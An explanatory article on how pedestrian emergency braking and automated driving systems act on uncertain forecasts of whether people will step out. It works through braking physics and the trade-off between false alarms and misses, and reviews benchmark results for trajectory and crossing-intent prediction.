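# When protective AI should intervene on uncertain predictions of what people will do

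## Why must a protective system act before it knows what a person will do?

Protective systems in cars have to act on forecasts of what other people will do, because by the time a person has done it, the car may have no room left to avoid a collision. One such system is automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver-assistance function that brakes when it predicts an imminent collision; pedestrian AEB brakes for people on foot. Another is an automated driving system, which does all the driving within set conditions, as in a robotaxi. Both carry out protective interventions, which are actions a system takes on its own to prevent harm, such as giving a warning, slowing down or braking hard in an emergency.

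The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) (2026), in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, reported that manufacturers had fulfilled a 2016 pledge to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. Pedestrians account for 23% of the 1.19 million road deaths each year, according to World Health Organization figures that Vinkestijn and You (2026) cite in *GLANCE-LT*, a paper on forecasting whether people will cross. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (2026) states that preventing pedestrian injuries requires anticipating risky encounters early as well as detecting imminent collisions.

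### One step off the kerb

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). A pedestrian ahead stands 1 m from the strip of road the car will pass over, and the sensors have a clear view. The system needs 0.2 s to register a change and apply the brakes, which then slow the car at 8 m/s². If the pedestrian sets off, they walk at 1.4 m/s.

These numbers are reasonable, if slightly optimistic about the car's performance. *An Open Simulation Approach to Identify Chances and Limitations* (2013), a study from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, put the detection delay at about 0.5 s for the single-camera systems of its day and 0.2 s for more advanced sensors. It assumed peak braking of about 10 m/s² on a dry road, but with pumps that took half a second to reach it, so a steady 8 m/s² is a reasonable approximation. The walking speed matches the 5 km/h of the adult test mannequin that crosses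 from the right in the US federal rule for automatic emergency braking.

The car covers 13.9 × 0.2 = 2.8 m during the delay, then needs v²/2a = 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12.1 m to brake to a halt, for a total of just under 15 m. The walker reaches the car's path in 1 / 1.4 = 0.71 s, and in that time an unbraked car covers 9.9 m.

Now suppose the car is 9.9 m away when the pedestrian's foot moves, and it brakes in response to that movement. It rolls 2.8 m before the brakes take effect, which leaves 7.1 m to slow down. After those 7.1 m it is still moving at √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 7.1) = 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Braking has delayed the car by only about a tenth of a second, so the pedestrian is about 16 cm into its path when it arrives, and the corner of the car hits them.

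The following results show the effect of braking at different moments. The injury column uses the same curve as *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark for self-driving software in simulated traffic, which puts the chance of a serious or worse injury at 1 / (1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288v)), where v is the impact speed in m/s. The curve is rough at low speeds, since it gives a 4% chance even when v is zero.

| Brakes come on | Speed at impact | Chance of serious injury |
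|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 km/h | 70% |
| 0.5 s after the step | 43 km/h | 58% |
| 0.2 s after the step | 32 km/h | 35% |
| At the instant of the step | 21 km/h | 19% |
| 0.15 s before the step | Car stops in time | None |

Late braking is worth having because it halves the chance of serious injury here. But even a system with no delay would hit the pedestrian at 21 km/h, so faster sensors and computers can only reduce the problem.

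Time to collision is the distance to the person divided by the car's speed. The car needs 1.07 s of it to stop: v/2a = 0.87 s for braking plus 0.2 s for the delay. The step gives 0.71 s, so the car must start responding 0.35 s before the step, while the pedestrian is still standing.

Even after a person steps out, they may still stop before reaching the car's path. By the German study's estimate, a person walking at 5 km/h can stop comfortably within about 60 cm, so someone who sets off from 1 m away can still do so before the path for the first 40 cm, or nearly 0.3 s. If the system waits until the person can no longer stop comfortably, and then needs its usual 0.2 s, it applies the brakes about half a second after the step and the car hits the person at 43 km/h.

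The distance of 9.9 m was chosen because it is the worst case. If the car is 15 m away when the person steps out, it can react and stop in time. If it is much closer than 10 m, its front passes before the person reaches its path, though they could still walk into its side. The dangerous band is about 5 m long, and the car crosses it in roughly a third of a second. Most people standing at a kerb do not step out in that time, so nearly every car that fails to brake for them passes without hitting them.

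Emergency braking also needs the least foresight of any intervention. Slowing at a gentler 3 m/s² takes 35 m, so the car would have to begin 1.8 s before the pedestrian steps out. Warning a human driver takes even longer. Vinkestijn and You calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 s to stop from speeds between 30 and 70 km/h, and conclude that a vehicle has to know two to four seconds ahead that a pedestrian will cross. Crossings are much harder to foresee that far ahead.

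### From sensor to brake

A car's protective system turns sensor readings into a brake command in stages. Cameras, radar or LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the scene many times a second. Software groups the readings into objects, classifies some of them as people, and tracks each object between frames to estimate its speed. The system then predicts how each person might move over the next few seconds. In the threat assessment stage, it compares those possible movements with the car's own path to estimate how likely a collision is and how soon it would happen. The system brakes if the result passes a limit.

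*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) gives the later stages in a few lines of pseudocode. For each pedestrian, a prediction model produces a spread of possible future positions, and the fraction that overlaps the car's future positions serves as the probability of collision. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the algorithm divides the time the car needs for braking by the time to collision and triggers an emergency stop once this ratio passes a second threshold. The danger therefore has to be both likely enough and urgent enough. For the car at 50 km/h, braking becomes urgent at about 15 m, a distance set by physics, but the likelihood is harder to determine. If one in five predicted futures takes the pedestrian into the road, the system has a third of a second to decide whether a 20% probability justifies braking.

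Errors at each stage carry into the next, so designers often require repeated evidence. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a last-resort braking channel that runs beside the main self-driving software and has its own LiDAR. It keeps only the laser returns from inside the corridor the car's body will sweep. Because an object's position is available before its speed, the channel can brake on position alone if the object occupies the emergency zone for a required number of scans. If the object is already close and blocks enough of the corridor, the channel brakes at once. With a usable speed estimate, it also checks whether the object will still be in the way when the car gets there. That prediction must also persist over consecutive scans, so that one noisy reading does not stop the car.

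Such a channel ignores the pedestrian standing 1 m outside the corridor. It leaves them to the main software, whose job includes forecasting.

That forecast may be of an intention, an action or a trajectory, and the vocabulary is inconsistent. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) separates the notions. An intention is a state of mind that nobody can observe directly, such as wanting to get to the shop opposite. An action is the observable event of crossing in front of the car. People with the intention may never cross because traffic prevents them. Whether crossing endangers anyone depends on where the person ends up relative to the vehicle. A trajectory is the sequence of positions a person occupies, and trajectory prediction forecasts it for the next few seconds. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches.

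*Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the example of someone at a bus stop who steps into the road to look for the bus. A system that follows only the person's trajectory may register a crossing, though the person does not want to cross. Someone who badly wants to cross may also stand still. Even the "true" intentions that researchers train on are estimates. For one widely used dataset, human viewers watched clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross, and the dataset's makers averaged the answers. Rasouli and Kotseruba also found that papers use "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often, nearly always for predicting actions. In that common sense, intention prediction means estimating whether a person will perform a given action, such as crossing, before the action begins. For the pedestrian 1 m from the path, that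 estimate would have to provide the missing 0.35 s.

### Four outcomes

Any system that acts on such estimates will sometimes make one of two errors. A false alarm is an intervention when there would have been no collision without it. A missed harm is a collision that the system could have prevented or made less severe, but did not because it acted too late or not at all. Otherwise, the system either intervenes justifiably or correctly does nothing.

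In a hypothetical example, 100 pedestrians are standing at the kerb, and 10 of them will step out close enough in front of a car to be hit. The car's system brakes whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that someone will step out. It brakes for some of the 10 and some of the other 90, and does not brake for the rest of either group.

| | System brakes | System does not brake |
|---|---|---|
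| Avoidable collision ahead | Justified intervention: 6 | Missed harm: 4 |
| No collision ahead | False alarm: 5 | Correct restraint: 85 |

The system brakes in only about 6% of harmless cases, but these false alarms make up 45% of all brakings. On a real street, far fewer than one pedestrian in ten steps out in front of any given car, and the rarer the danger, the larger the share of brakings that are false alarms.

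*HABIT* calculates the false-alarm rate by dividing the number of brakings in which no pedestrian crossed by the total number of brakings. Such rates are hard to measure on a real road, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. A pedestrian who was about to step out but stayed put on noticing the car slow looks the same in the record as one who never meant to cross.

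Reducing missed harms tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa, because people who will step out and people who will not look partly alike, so their predicted probabilities overlap. Say that 10 people will step out. With a threshold of 50%, the car fails to brake for four of them and brakes for five people who were staying put. Lowering the threshold to 20% cuts the missed harms to one but raises the false alarms to twelve. A better predictor, one that separates the two groups more, could reduce both errors, but for any given predictor, changing the threshold only trades one for the other.

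Observing for longer usually improves the forecast, but the car gets closer in the meantime. In the running example, checking for an extra tenth of a second after the step raises the impact speed from 32 to 36 km/h. *How do drivers negotiate intersections with pedestrians?* (2020) describes the designer's target for warnings and braking as a compromise between intervening so early that it upsets the driver and so late that the crash can no longer be avoided.

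### Who is driving

Where that compromise should lie depends heavily on whether a human is driving. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) leaves AEB out of its levels of driving automation because AEB intervenes only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. At the lower levels, the person in the seat is still driving even when the car steers and keeps its speed by itself, according to SAE Update's chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task, including avoiding crashes.

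In a car with AEB, the driver is the main protection. The stated purpose of the US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where drivers brake too little or not at all. If AEB misses the pedestrian at the kerb, the driver may still have seen them, and is no worse off than in a car without AEB unless they have come to rely on it. A false alarm brakes the car when the driver did not need help. This can startle the driver or cause a following car to hit theirs from behind, and if it happens often, they may switch the system off.

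Designers have limited when automatic emergency braking (AEB) can act. The German study reports a commonly agreed constraint that the car should brake by itself only once a human driver can no longer avoid the accident. It attributes this constraint to the Vienna Convention's requirement that drivers stay in command and to worries about liability for false interventions. Because a pedestrian can stop almost instantly, the point at which the driver can no longer avoid the accident may come only fractions of a second before impact. *Vision Zero* (2019) reports that engineers tune AEB for an extremely small rate of false alarms and accept more misses as a result. The paper also proposes a milder braking function that limits how abruptly the deceleration builds. Its false alarms would do less harm, so it could act on weaker evidence.

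An automated driving system has no attentive driver behind it, or at Level 3 only one who may need time to take over. If the system misses a pedestrian, the only remaining protection is whatever backup the builder has fitted, such as Pan and colleagues' separate channel. Detecting a pedestrian also doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid them. Vinkestijn and You recount the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an experimental self-driving car detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the collision but still hit them. False alarms still matter, for the passengers and the cars behind. AEB is inactive for nearly all of a journey, but an automated system acts on its forecasts continuously, so an overly cautious one keeps hesitating at kerbs.

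Unlike AEB, the automated system can choose its speed well in advance. A car that reacts only to the step can stop in time if v/2a + 0.2 s is no more than 0.71 s. With braking at 8 m/s², that holds up to 8.2 m/s, a little under 30 km/h. The car needs to predict whether the person will step out only when it is going faster than that, and the faster it goes, the earlier it needs the prediction. A robotaxi could in principle drop below 30 km/h for every person standing within a metre of its path, but on a busy shopping street it would then hardly ever go faster.

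## How far off are predictions of where people and vehicles will go?

Above about 30 km/h, a car has to predict whether the person at the kerb will step out, and most systems do this by forecasting the person's trajectory. On public benchmarks, the best predictors now forecast a road user's position several seconds ahead to within about 1.1 m, counting only the closest of six guesses. With a single guess, the error on one leading benchmark is about 4 m. In the running example, the pedestrian was 1 m from the car's path.

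### From straight lines to six futures

The simplest predictor assumes that a road user will keep their current speed and direction. For a car on an empty motorway, this constant-velocity forecast can hold for several seconds. It fails for the person standing at the kerb, because it predicts that they will stay there indefinitely. For someone walking towards the kerb, it predicts that they will continue into the road, even if they are about to stop. Engineers can add variants. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) used a version with six futures, in which the road user keeps going, veers slightly left, veers slightly right, speeds up, brakes moderately or brakes hard.

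Learned predictors use more of the scene. These neural networks take in the last few seconds of every nearby road user's movement and a detailed map that stores lanes, crossings and road edges as strings of labelled points. An encoder turns each road user and each piece of map into a list of numbers. It then updates the lists using attention, which calculates how much each item should influence the others, so that a cyclist's numbers also reflect the bend ahead and the lorry alongside. A decoder then uses these lists to predict several future paths (usually six), called modes, and gives each a confidence score.

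A predictor needs several modes because the same past can lead to different futures. A car nearing a junction may turn left or go straight on, and its movement so far may not show which. A network trained to output a single path with low average error would tend to predict a path between the two that no car takes.

Training a network to predict several modes is difficult because each recording shows only one outcome. If the car turned left, the recording doesn't show that it could equally well have gone straight on. Networks are therefore usually trained by a winner-take-all method, in which the network makes six guesses and only the one closest to the recorded path is corrected. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) defines the winner as the guess k with the smallest total distance Σ‖ŷₜᵏ − yₜ‖ from the recorded path, where ŷₜᵏ is the guessed position at time step t and yₜ the real one. Training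 also raises the scores of guesses that end near the real endpoint. Over many thousands of scenes, some guesses specialise in turning and others in going straight on. Correcting all six every time would pull them towards the same average path.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two side effects in *Mode-as-Sequence*. Several guesses can be nearly identical, so they cover fewer possible futures. The scores also become muddled, because one of two nearly identical paths counts as right and the other as wrong. Their predictor, ModeSeq, makes its guesses one at a time, taking earlier ones into account, and training rewards the first guess that lands close enough to the truth. In their tests, this reward rule lowered the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6% and added less than 4 cm to the endpoint error.

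Winner-take-all training probably also makes networks worse at predicting rare events. A network learns to use one of its guesses for a particular future only if that future comes up often enough for the guess to win. People seldom step out in front of moving cars, so a network with six guesses can usually reduce its error more by covering the ordinary ways of walking along a pavement.

### Scoring a forecast

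Four measures are the most common in the benchmarks. In the formulas, K is the number of guesses, T is the last time step, and p is the predictor's score for the guess with the closest endpoint.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| minADE (minimum average displacement error) | minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜᵏ − yₜ‖ | Average distance from the truth along the closest guess |
| minFDE (minimum final displacement error) | minₖ ‖ŷ_Tᵏ − y_T‖ | Distance from the truth at the last moment, for the closest endpoint |
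| Miss rate | Share of cases in which minFDE exceeds a limit | How often no guess ends near the truth |
| Brier-minFDE | minFDE + (1 − p)² | Endpoint error plus a penalty for having doubted the closest guess |

Suppose a predictor looks 3 s ahead and makes three guesses about where a pedestrian standing at the kerb will go. The pedestrian then crosses at 1.4 m/s and is 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2 m into the road after 1, 2 and 3 s.

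| Guess | Score | Errors at 1, 2 and 3 s | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the kerb | 0.7 | 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 m | 2.8 m | 4.2 m |
| Walks along the pavement at 1.4 m/s | 0.2 | 2.0, 4.0, 5.9 m | 4.0 m | 5.9 m |
| Crosses at 1.2 m/s | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 m |

The minADE is 0.4 m and the minFDE is 0.6 m, and with a limit of 2 m the case is not a miss. The forecast is excellent by those three measures, but the predictor gave a 70% score to the person staying on the kerb, and a car that acted on the top guess would not have braked. Only Brier-minFDE includes a penalty for the 10% score given to the true future, which brings it to 0.6 + 0.9² = 1.41. That penalty cannot exceed 1, so giving the true future no chance would add only the equivalent of one metre of error.

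The 2 m limit in the Argoverse 2 benchmark is also generous for this purpose. A forecast that leaves a pedestrian on the kerb counts as correct even if they end up 1.9 m into the road.

### Benchmark results

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, holds over 500,000 segments of recorded driving. Its headline figures are averaged over forecasts 3, 5 and 8 s ahead, and the error allowed before a forecast counts as a miss grows with the horizon. On the test data, Zhou and colleagues report an endpoint error of 1.08 m and a miss rate of 12.4% for a single ModeSeq network with six guesses. A combination of several networks scored 1.18 m and 12.0%. The table shows the combination's results by type of road user, along with miss rates for Parallel ModeSeq, a related network that forecasts interacting road users jointly.

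| Road user | Endpoint error, best of six | Miss rate, one road user | Miss rate, joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1.40 m | 11% | 28% |
| Pedestrians | 0.71 m | 8% | 36% |
| Cyclists | 1.41 m | 17% | 49% |
| All | 1.18 m | 12% | 38% |

The bottom row is the unweighted mean of the other three, so cyclists count for a third of it no matter how few there are.

Pedestrians have the smallest errors largely because they are slow. Over 5.3 s, the average of the three prediction horizons, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 7.5 m and a car at 30 km/h covers 44 m. Relative to those distances, the pedestrian error is about three times the vehicle error.

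The joint figures are much worse. A joint guess succeeds only if it places both road users within the limits. If each road user alone had a 12% chance of a miss, and the misses were independent, a pair would fail 1 − 0.88² = 23% of the time. The real figure of 38% is higher partly because this benchmark selects pairs that affect each other. The six joint guesses also have to cover combinations of futures, and six futures for each of two road users make 36 pairs. Pedestrians are the easiest category to predict alone, but their miss rate in joint forecasts is 36%. Interactions in which a person decides whether to go by watching what the car does matter most for a protective system. Joint forecasting has improved a good deal on Waymo's own baseline network, which misses 78% of the time, but the best rival entry that Zhou and colleagues list still misses 42%.

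The Argoverse 2 benchmark uses recordings from six cities and requires forecasts 6 s ahead. On it, ModeSeq has an endpoint error of 1.26 m and a miss rate of 14%. MoCAR, published in October 2026, has an endpoint error of 1.17 m and a miss rate of 13%. Bouzidi and colleagues noted in 2025 that only 8 cm of error separated the top 20 entries on Waymo's benchmark.

### One guess against six

A car can't tell in advance which of a predictor's six guesses will turn out to be closest. On Argoverse 2, the guess that MoCAR scores highest ends 4.08 m from the true position on average, three and a half times the 1.17 m for the closest of its six guesses. Of the predictors that Xu and colleagues compared, the one with the most accurate top-scored guess was still off by 3.74 m.

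How much this matters depends on the planner, the software that chooses the car's own path and speed. One of the two planners that Bouzidi and colleagues tested uses only the most probable path for each road user, a common design because it is simple and quick. The 4 m figure is the relevant one for that planner. The other prepares for several predicted paths at once and delays committing to one until the situation becomes clearer. It benefits when one of those paths is correct, but it also has to allow for the wrong ones, and if it guarded fully against all of them it would keep slowing for people who were not going to step out.

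Good scores would solve much of this, since the planner could then concentrate on the likely guesses. MoCAR's Brier-minFDE is 1.83, so its average penalty for scoring the closest guess below 1 is 1.83 − 1.17 = 0.66. Giving every guess the same score of one sixth would make the penalty (5/6)² = 0.69. MoCAR's scores are thus little better than equal scores at singling out the closest guess, although this comparison understates their quality because near copies share a score between them. Xu and colleagues add that they tested the scores only for ranking, and whether such scores work as probabilities is a separate question.

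### Easy cases in the average

Most traffic is predictable, but sharp turns are harder to predict. In Xu and colleagues' validation data, about 12% of road users change heading by 45 degrees or more during the forecast period. MoCAR misses 28% of these and 12% of the rest. Because sharp turns are uncommon, its overall miss rate is only 13%. An older predictor, QCNet, misses 36% of the sharp turns.

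Stationary vehicles make averages look better still. Diuzhev and Yudin (2026), in *MC-DeTra*, separated moving vehicles from stationary ones in Waymo recordings and forecast both 5 s ahead. For moving vehicles, the best of six guesses was off by 1.99 m and the miss rate was 29%. Weighting the two groups equally lowered these to 1.06 m and 15%, which implies an error of about 13 cm and almost no misses for the stationary ones. Pooling all the vehicles would lower both figures further, because most vehicles in city scenes are stationary.

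The number of large errors can also change more than the average error. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* predicts where pedestrians at one junction in Aachen, Germany, will be 2.4 s later. The researchers trained a network with an especially heavy penalty for large errors. The average endpoint error fell by 9%, from 0.55 to 0.50 m, while the number of endpoint errors above 1 m fell by 20%. The data come from a single site and the researchers chose the 1 m limit themselves, but errors above 1 m are the ones that matter for a pedestrian standing 1 m from a car's path.

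All these figures come from benchmarks that give the predictor clean, labelled tracks of past movement, as if the car had found each road user and followed them correctly. In traffic, the tracking software sometimes loses a person behind a van or confuses two people in a crowd. In *HiMAP*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure on Argoverse 2 by removing the identities that link one detection to the next. QCNet's best-of-six endpoint error rose from 1.29 to 3.23 m, and its miss rate from 16% to 52%. Retraining QCNet without identities cut the miss rate to 21%, and a predictor that the team designed to work without them reached 17%. Ordinary QCNet needed about 1.4 s of fresh tracking to outperform that predictor, and vehicles in the data travelled 10.7 m on average in that time. The car in the running example had 0.71 s in total once the pedestrian moved.

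Forecast errors leave out road users the car never detects, because it makes no forecast for them. Diuzhev and Yudin tested a network that does its own detection, and scored its forecasts at a setting where it finds 80% of the vehicles. The forecasting results exclude the other 20%. Missed detections are the worst failures for a protective system, because it cannot brake for someone it has not detected.

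### Lower error and safer driving

Displacement error counts every metre of error equally. If a car in the next lane ends up a metre further along that lane than forecast, it usually matters little, but a metre sideways can mean that the car has cut in. The metric also gives a parked car across the street the same weight as a cyclist about to swerve. A predictor could therefore rank higher on a benchmark without making any car safer, and several teams have checked whether this happens.

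In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues connected eight predictors to two planners and ran them in simulated traffic. Each run got a driving score that combined safety, speed and smoothness. The predictors' average error on recorded data had no significant relationship with the driving score.

The team attributed most of this to what they call the dynamics gap. In a recording, other road users reacted to the car that made it. A car that uses a different forecast drives differently, and the others react to that. When the team measured the error during the simulated drives instead, it correlated much more closely with the driving score. The dynamics gap accounted for 77% of the discrepancy with one planner and 70% with the other.

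Computing time mattered too. With the more sophisticated planner running in real time, constant-velocity extrapolation led to better driving than any learned predictor, scoring 0.753 against 0.649 for the best of them. It needed about a millisecond per forecast, while the more elaborate networks needed 24 ms or more. When the simulator ran at a thirtieth of real speed, giving slow predictors time to finish, one of the simpler networks scored slightly higher than extrapolation, 0.766 to 0.761. The predictors and hardware are now old, but computing time is still a problem. ModeSeq takes 143 ms to produce six guesses one after another, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2 m, and Zhou and colleagues built the parallel version to cut this to about 48 ms. The simulator study gives weaker evidence about collisions, because its more sophisticated planner rarely hit anything and the team instead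 counted coming within 1 m of another road user as unsafe.

Bouzidi and colleagues repeated the exercise with stronger predictors in nuPlan, a simulator built on over 1,300 hours of real driving, and picked out scenes in which road users' paths conflict. Higher benchmark accuracy did not always bring better driving. In some cases, the car drove as well or better with networks that had up to 86% fewer parameters. The other road users in this simulator replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the dynamics gap cannot explain the result. Bouzidi and colleagues point to how well a predictor suits the planner and whether its forecasts stay consistent from one moment to the next. Benchmarks don't measure this consistency because they use only one forecast per scene. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between consistency and driving, so how much it matters is unsettled.

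*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 9,059 scenarios and for each of three learned predictors, simulated driving tended to be worse in scenes with lower displacement error, with correlations of about −0.34 to −0.42. This does not show that accuracy makes driving worse, because the comparison is between scenes rather than predictors, and the driving score includes efficiency. Fast-flowing traffic probably produces both larger errors in metres and quicker journeys, which would be enough to create the pattern. More usefully, the correlation between displacement error and collisions alone was close to zero.

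The same mismatch appears when a network plans the car's own path and researchers score that path by its distance from the one a human driver took. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators whether a planned path added a danger that the human's path did not have. In 151 difficult scenes, the planner with the lowest displacement error (2.44 m) added a danger in 65% of cases, and the planner with the highest (2.62 m) did so in 51%. Three planners with such similar errors cannot establish a trend, and the team left out scenes whose future was obviously uncertain, which matter most for intervention. Still, planners near the top of their benchmark added a danger more than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with treating a low error as a sign of safety. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a harsher test of two networks that plan a path directly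 from camera images. In simulated encounters with stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicles, they collided in 89% and 93% of runs.

Researchers have responded with measures that weight safety directly. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports the collision rate at every half-second up to 6 s, as well as the displacement error. Da and colleagues built a score that shifts with the scene. A small network estimates the probability P that the scene is critical, and the score is P × (spread of the guesses) + (1 − P) × (accuracy). The score therefore rewards covering many possible moves at a busy junction and being precise on a quiet road. Its correlation with driving performance was 0.18 to 0.27 across all three predictors, which improves on a negative correlation but still leaves most of the variation in driving unexplained.

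Collision counts treat a path that misses a pedestrian by 10 cm the same as one that misses by 3 m. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) introduces FutureRisk, which scores a path by how close it came to an unsafe state and for how long. FutureRisk agreed better with recorded collisions than earlier near-miss measures did, and it revealed differences among four planners that collision counts had hidden. Because it scores interactions after they have finished, it can help engineers choose between planners but cannot be used to decide whether a moving car should brake.

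## How well can a system tell that a pedestrian is about to cross?

Engineers can also train a network to predict only whether a pedestrian will cross in front of the car, rather than where the pedestrian will be. On the two most widely used datasets, the best networks are right about nine times in ten, one to two seconds ahead. Their scores drop when they predict further ahead or on streets unlike those they trained on. Part of their success also comes from the speed of the car that made the recording, which is no help when its driver has not noticed the pedestrian.

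### The standard test

Most researchers use a benchmark that Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos published in 2021. A neural network receives 16 frames of dashcam video, which last 0.53 s, and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross 1 to 2 s after the last frame. Typical inputs are the box around the pedestrian in each frame, the positions of their joints, the surrounding image and the car's speed. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a score above a cut-off counts as a prediction that the pedestrian will cross.

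A horizon of 1 to 2 s suits gentle braking, which in the running example had to begin 1.8 s before the step. But "crossing" in this test covers much more than the danger in that example, because it includes people who walk over a zebra crossing while the car waits at a red light.

Three datasets supply most of the recordings. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has over six hours of driving in central Toronto in clear weather, with labels for everyone close to the road. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 clips of 5 to 10 seconds from several places in North America and Europe. Researchers use either the full JAAD dataset or a "behaviour" subset, in which most people cross or are about to. According to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), the full version adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and do not cross. PSI (Pedestrian Situated Intent) has 110 videos in its first version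 and 204 in its second.

The last column below shows how often a program would be right if it ignored the video and always gave the more common answer. The shares for PIE and JAAD come from counts in Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*. The PSI 2.0 share follows from the scores in Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, although they describe non-crossers as the majority.

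| Dataset | Share who cross | Accuracy without looking |
|---|---|---|
| PIE | 28% | 72% |
| JAAD, full | 19% | 81% |
| JAAD, behaviour subset | 62% | 62% |
| PSI 2.0 | about 60% | about 60% |

In the standard test for PIE and JAAD, the label records whether the person went on to cross. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that PIE also has a separate label for the intention to cross, which averages the opinions of human viewers. PSI depends on human judgement throughout, with annotators judging the pedestrian's intention as the scene unfolds and explaining their answers in words.

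Viewers can disagree about whether a pedestrian wants to cross, and a yes-or-no label doesn't show this. If six out of ten think the pedestrian does, the majority label is yes, and a network that gives a score of 0.4 counts as wrong. Poor results on such labels may therefore partly reflect ambiguous pedestrians rather than a bad network.

### Nine right answers in ten

*SafeCrossNet* (Du, Xu et al., 2026) reports 91% accuracy on PIE and 90% on JAAD. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) reports 93% on PIE and 89% on the full JAAD. Accuracy on PIE has barely improved since 2022, when the best network in the *TrajFusionNet+* comparison already had 92%.

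Accuracy counts false alarms and missed crossers together, so researchers also report precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted crossers who do cross, and recall is the share of actual crossers whom the network predicts. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. On PIE, TrajFusionNet+ has a precision of 86%, a recall of 88% and an F1 of 0.87. On the full JAAD, the figures are 65%, 82% and 0.73. The table applies the precision and recall for each dataset to 1,000 pedestrians, with the same share of crossers as in that dataset.

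| Of 1,000 pedestrians | PIE | JAAD, full |
|---|---|---|
| Cross, and the network predicts it | 245 | 156 |
| Cross, and the network misses it | 33 | 34 |
| Do not cross, but the network predicts a crossing | 40 | 84 |
| Do not cross, and the network agrees | 682 | 726 |

The two accuracies are only four points apart, but on JAAD a third of the predicted crossings never happen. An older network, PedFormer, has the highest accuracy on the full JAAD in Landry and Akhloufi's comparison, 93%, but it missed more than half of the people who crossed (its recall was 46%). Those figures are consistent only if about 9% of its test cases were people who crossed, so its test data may have differed from the other networks' data.

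The full JAAD dataset is also easier because it includes people far from the road. The network in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) gets 93% on the full JAAD but 74% on the behaviour subset, where always answering "cross" would score 62%. The subset is closer to the problem of predicting what a pedestrian at the kerb will do, since most of the people in it are near the road and might cross.

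Scores on PSI 2.0 are similar to those on the JAAD subset. Ashayer and colleagues report 88% accuracy on the first version of PSI and 73% on the second.

| Dataset | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI 1.0 | Crossing | 95.5% | 84.0% |
| PSI 1.0 | Not crossing | 80.5% | 94.3% |
| PSI 2.0 | Crossing | 75.7% | 81.2% |
| PSI 2.0 | Not crossing | 69.8% | 61.4% |

On PSI 2.0, the network misses 19% of the pedestrians who cross and wrongly predicts that 39% of the others will. A car may do worse, because some of the network's inputs, such as whether the person hesitates or looks at the vehicle, come from annotators' written descriptions of the videos, which a car on the road would not have. Another group of inputs mixes traffic conditions with encoded text, and removing it cut accuracy on PSI 1.0 from 88% to 73%.

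### Two to four seconds ahead

Vinkestijn and You reviewed 40 papers on predicting pedestrian crossings. Only 14 tested forecasts more than 2 s ahead, and seven reached 4 s. One of the seven introduced CIPF, a 2023 network whose F1 score on the PIE dataset fell from 0.84 at 1 s to 0.61 at 4 s. Vinkestijn and You built GLANCE-LT to predict crossings at the longer horizons and also tested it on PIE.

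| Seconds ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPF, F1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| CIPF, accuracy | 91% | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| GLANCE-LT, F1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GLANCE-LT, accuracy | 87% | 85% | 84% | 81% |

The two teams tested differently, so the decline along each row is more informative than the gap between rows. In GLANCE-LT's test data, 27% of pedestrians cross at the 4 s horizon. A program that never predicted a crossing would be right 73% of the time, and one that always predicted a crossing would have an F1 of 0.43. GLANCE-LT scores well above both at 4 s, but by a much smaller margin than at 1 s.

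The best competing method that Vinkestijn and You retrained had an F1 of 0.64 at 4 s, only 0.02 below their own method's. PIE has 508 test cases at that horizon, so a few pedestrians could account for the difference. Vinkestijn and You also tuned each method's cut-off on half of the test set and scored it on the other half, which probably makes every method look a little better than it would on new streets.

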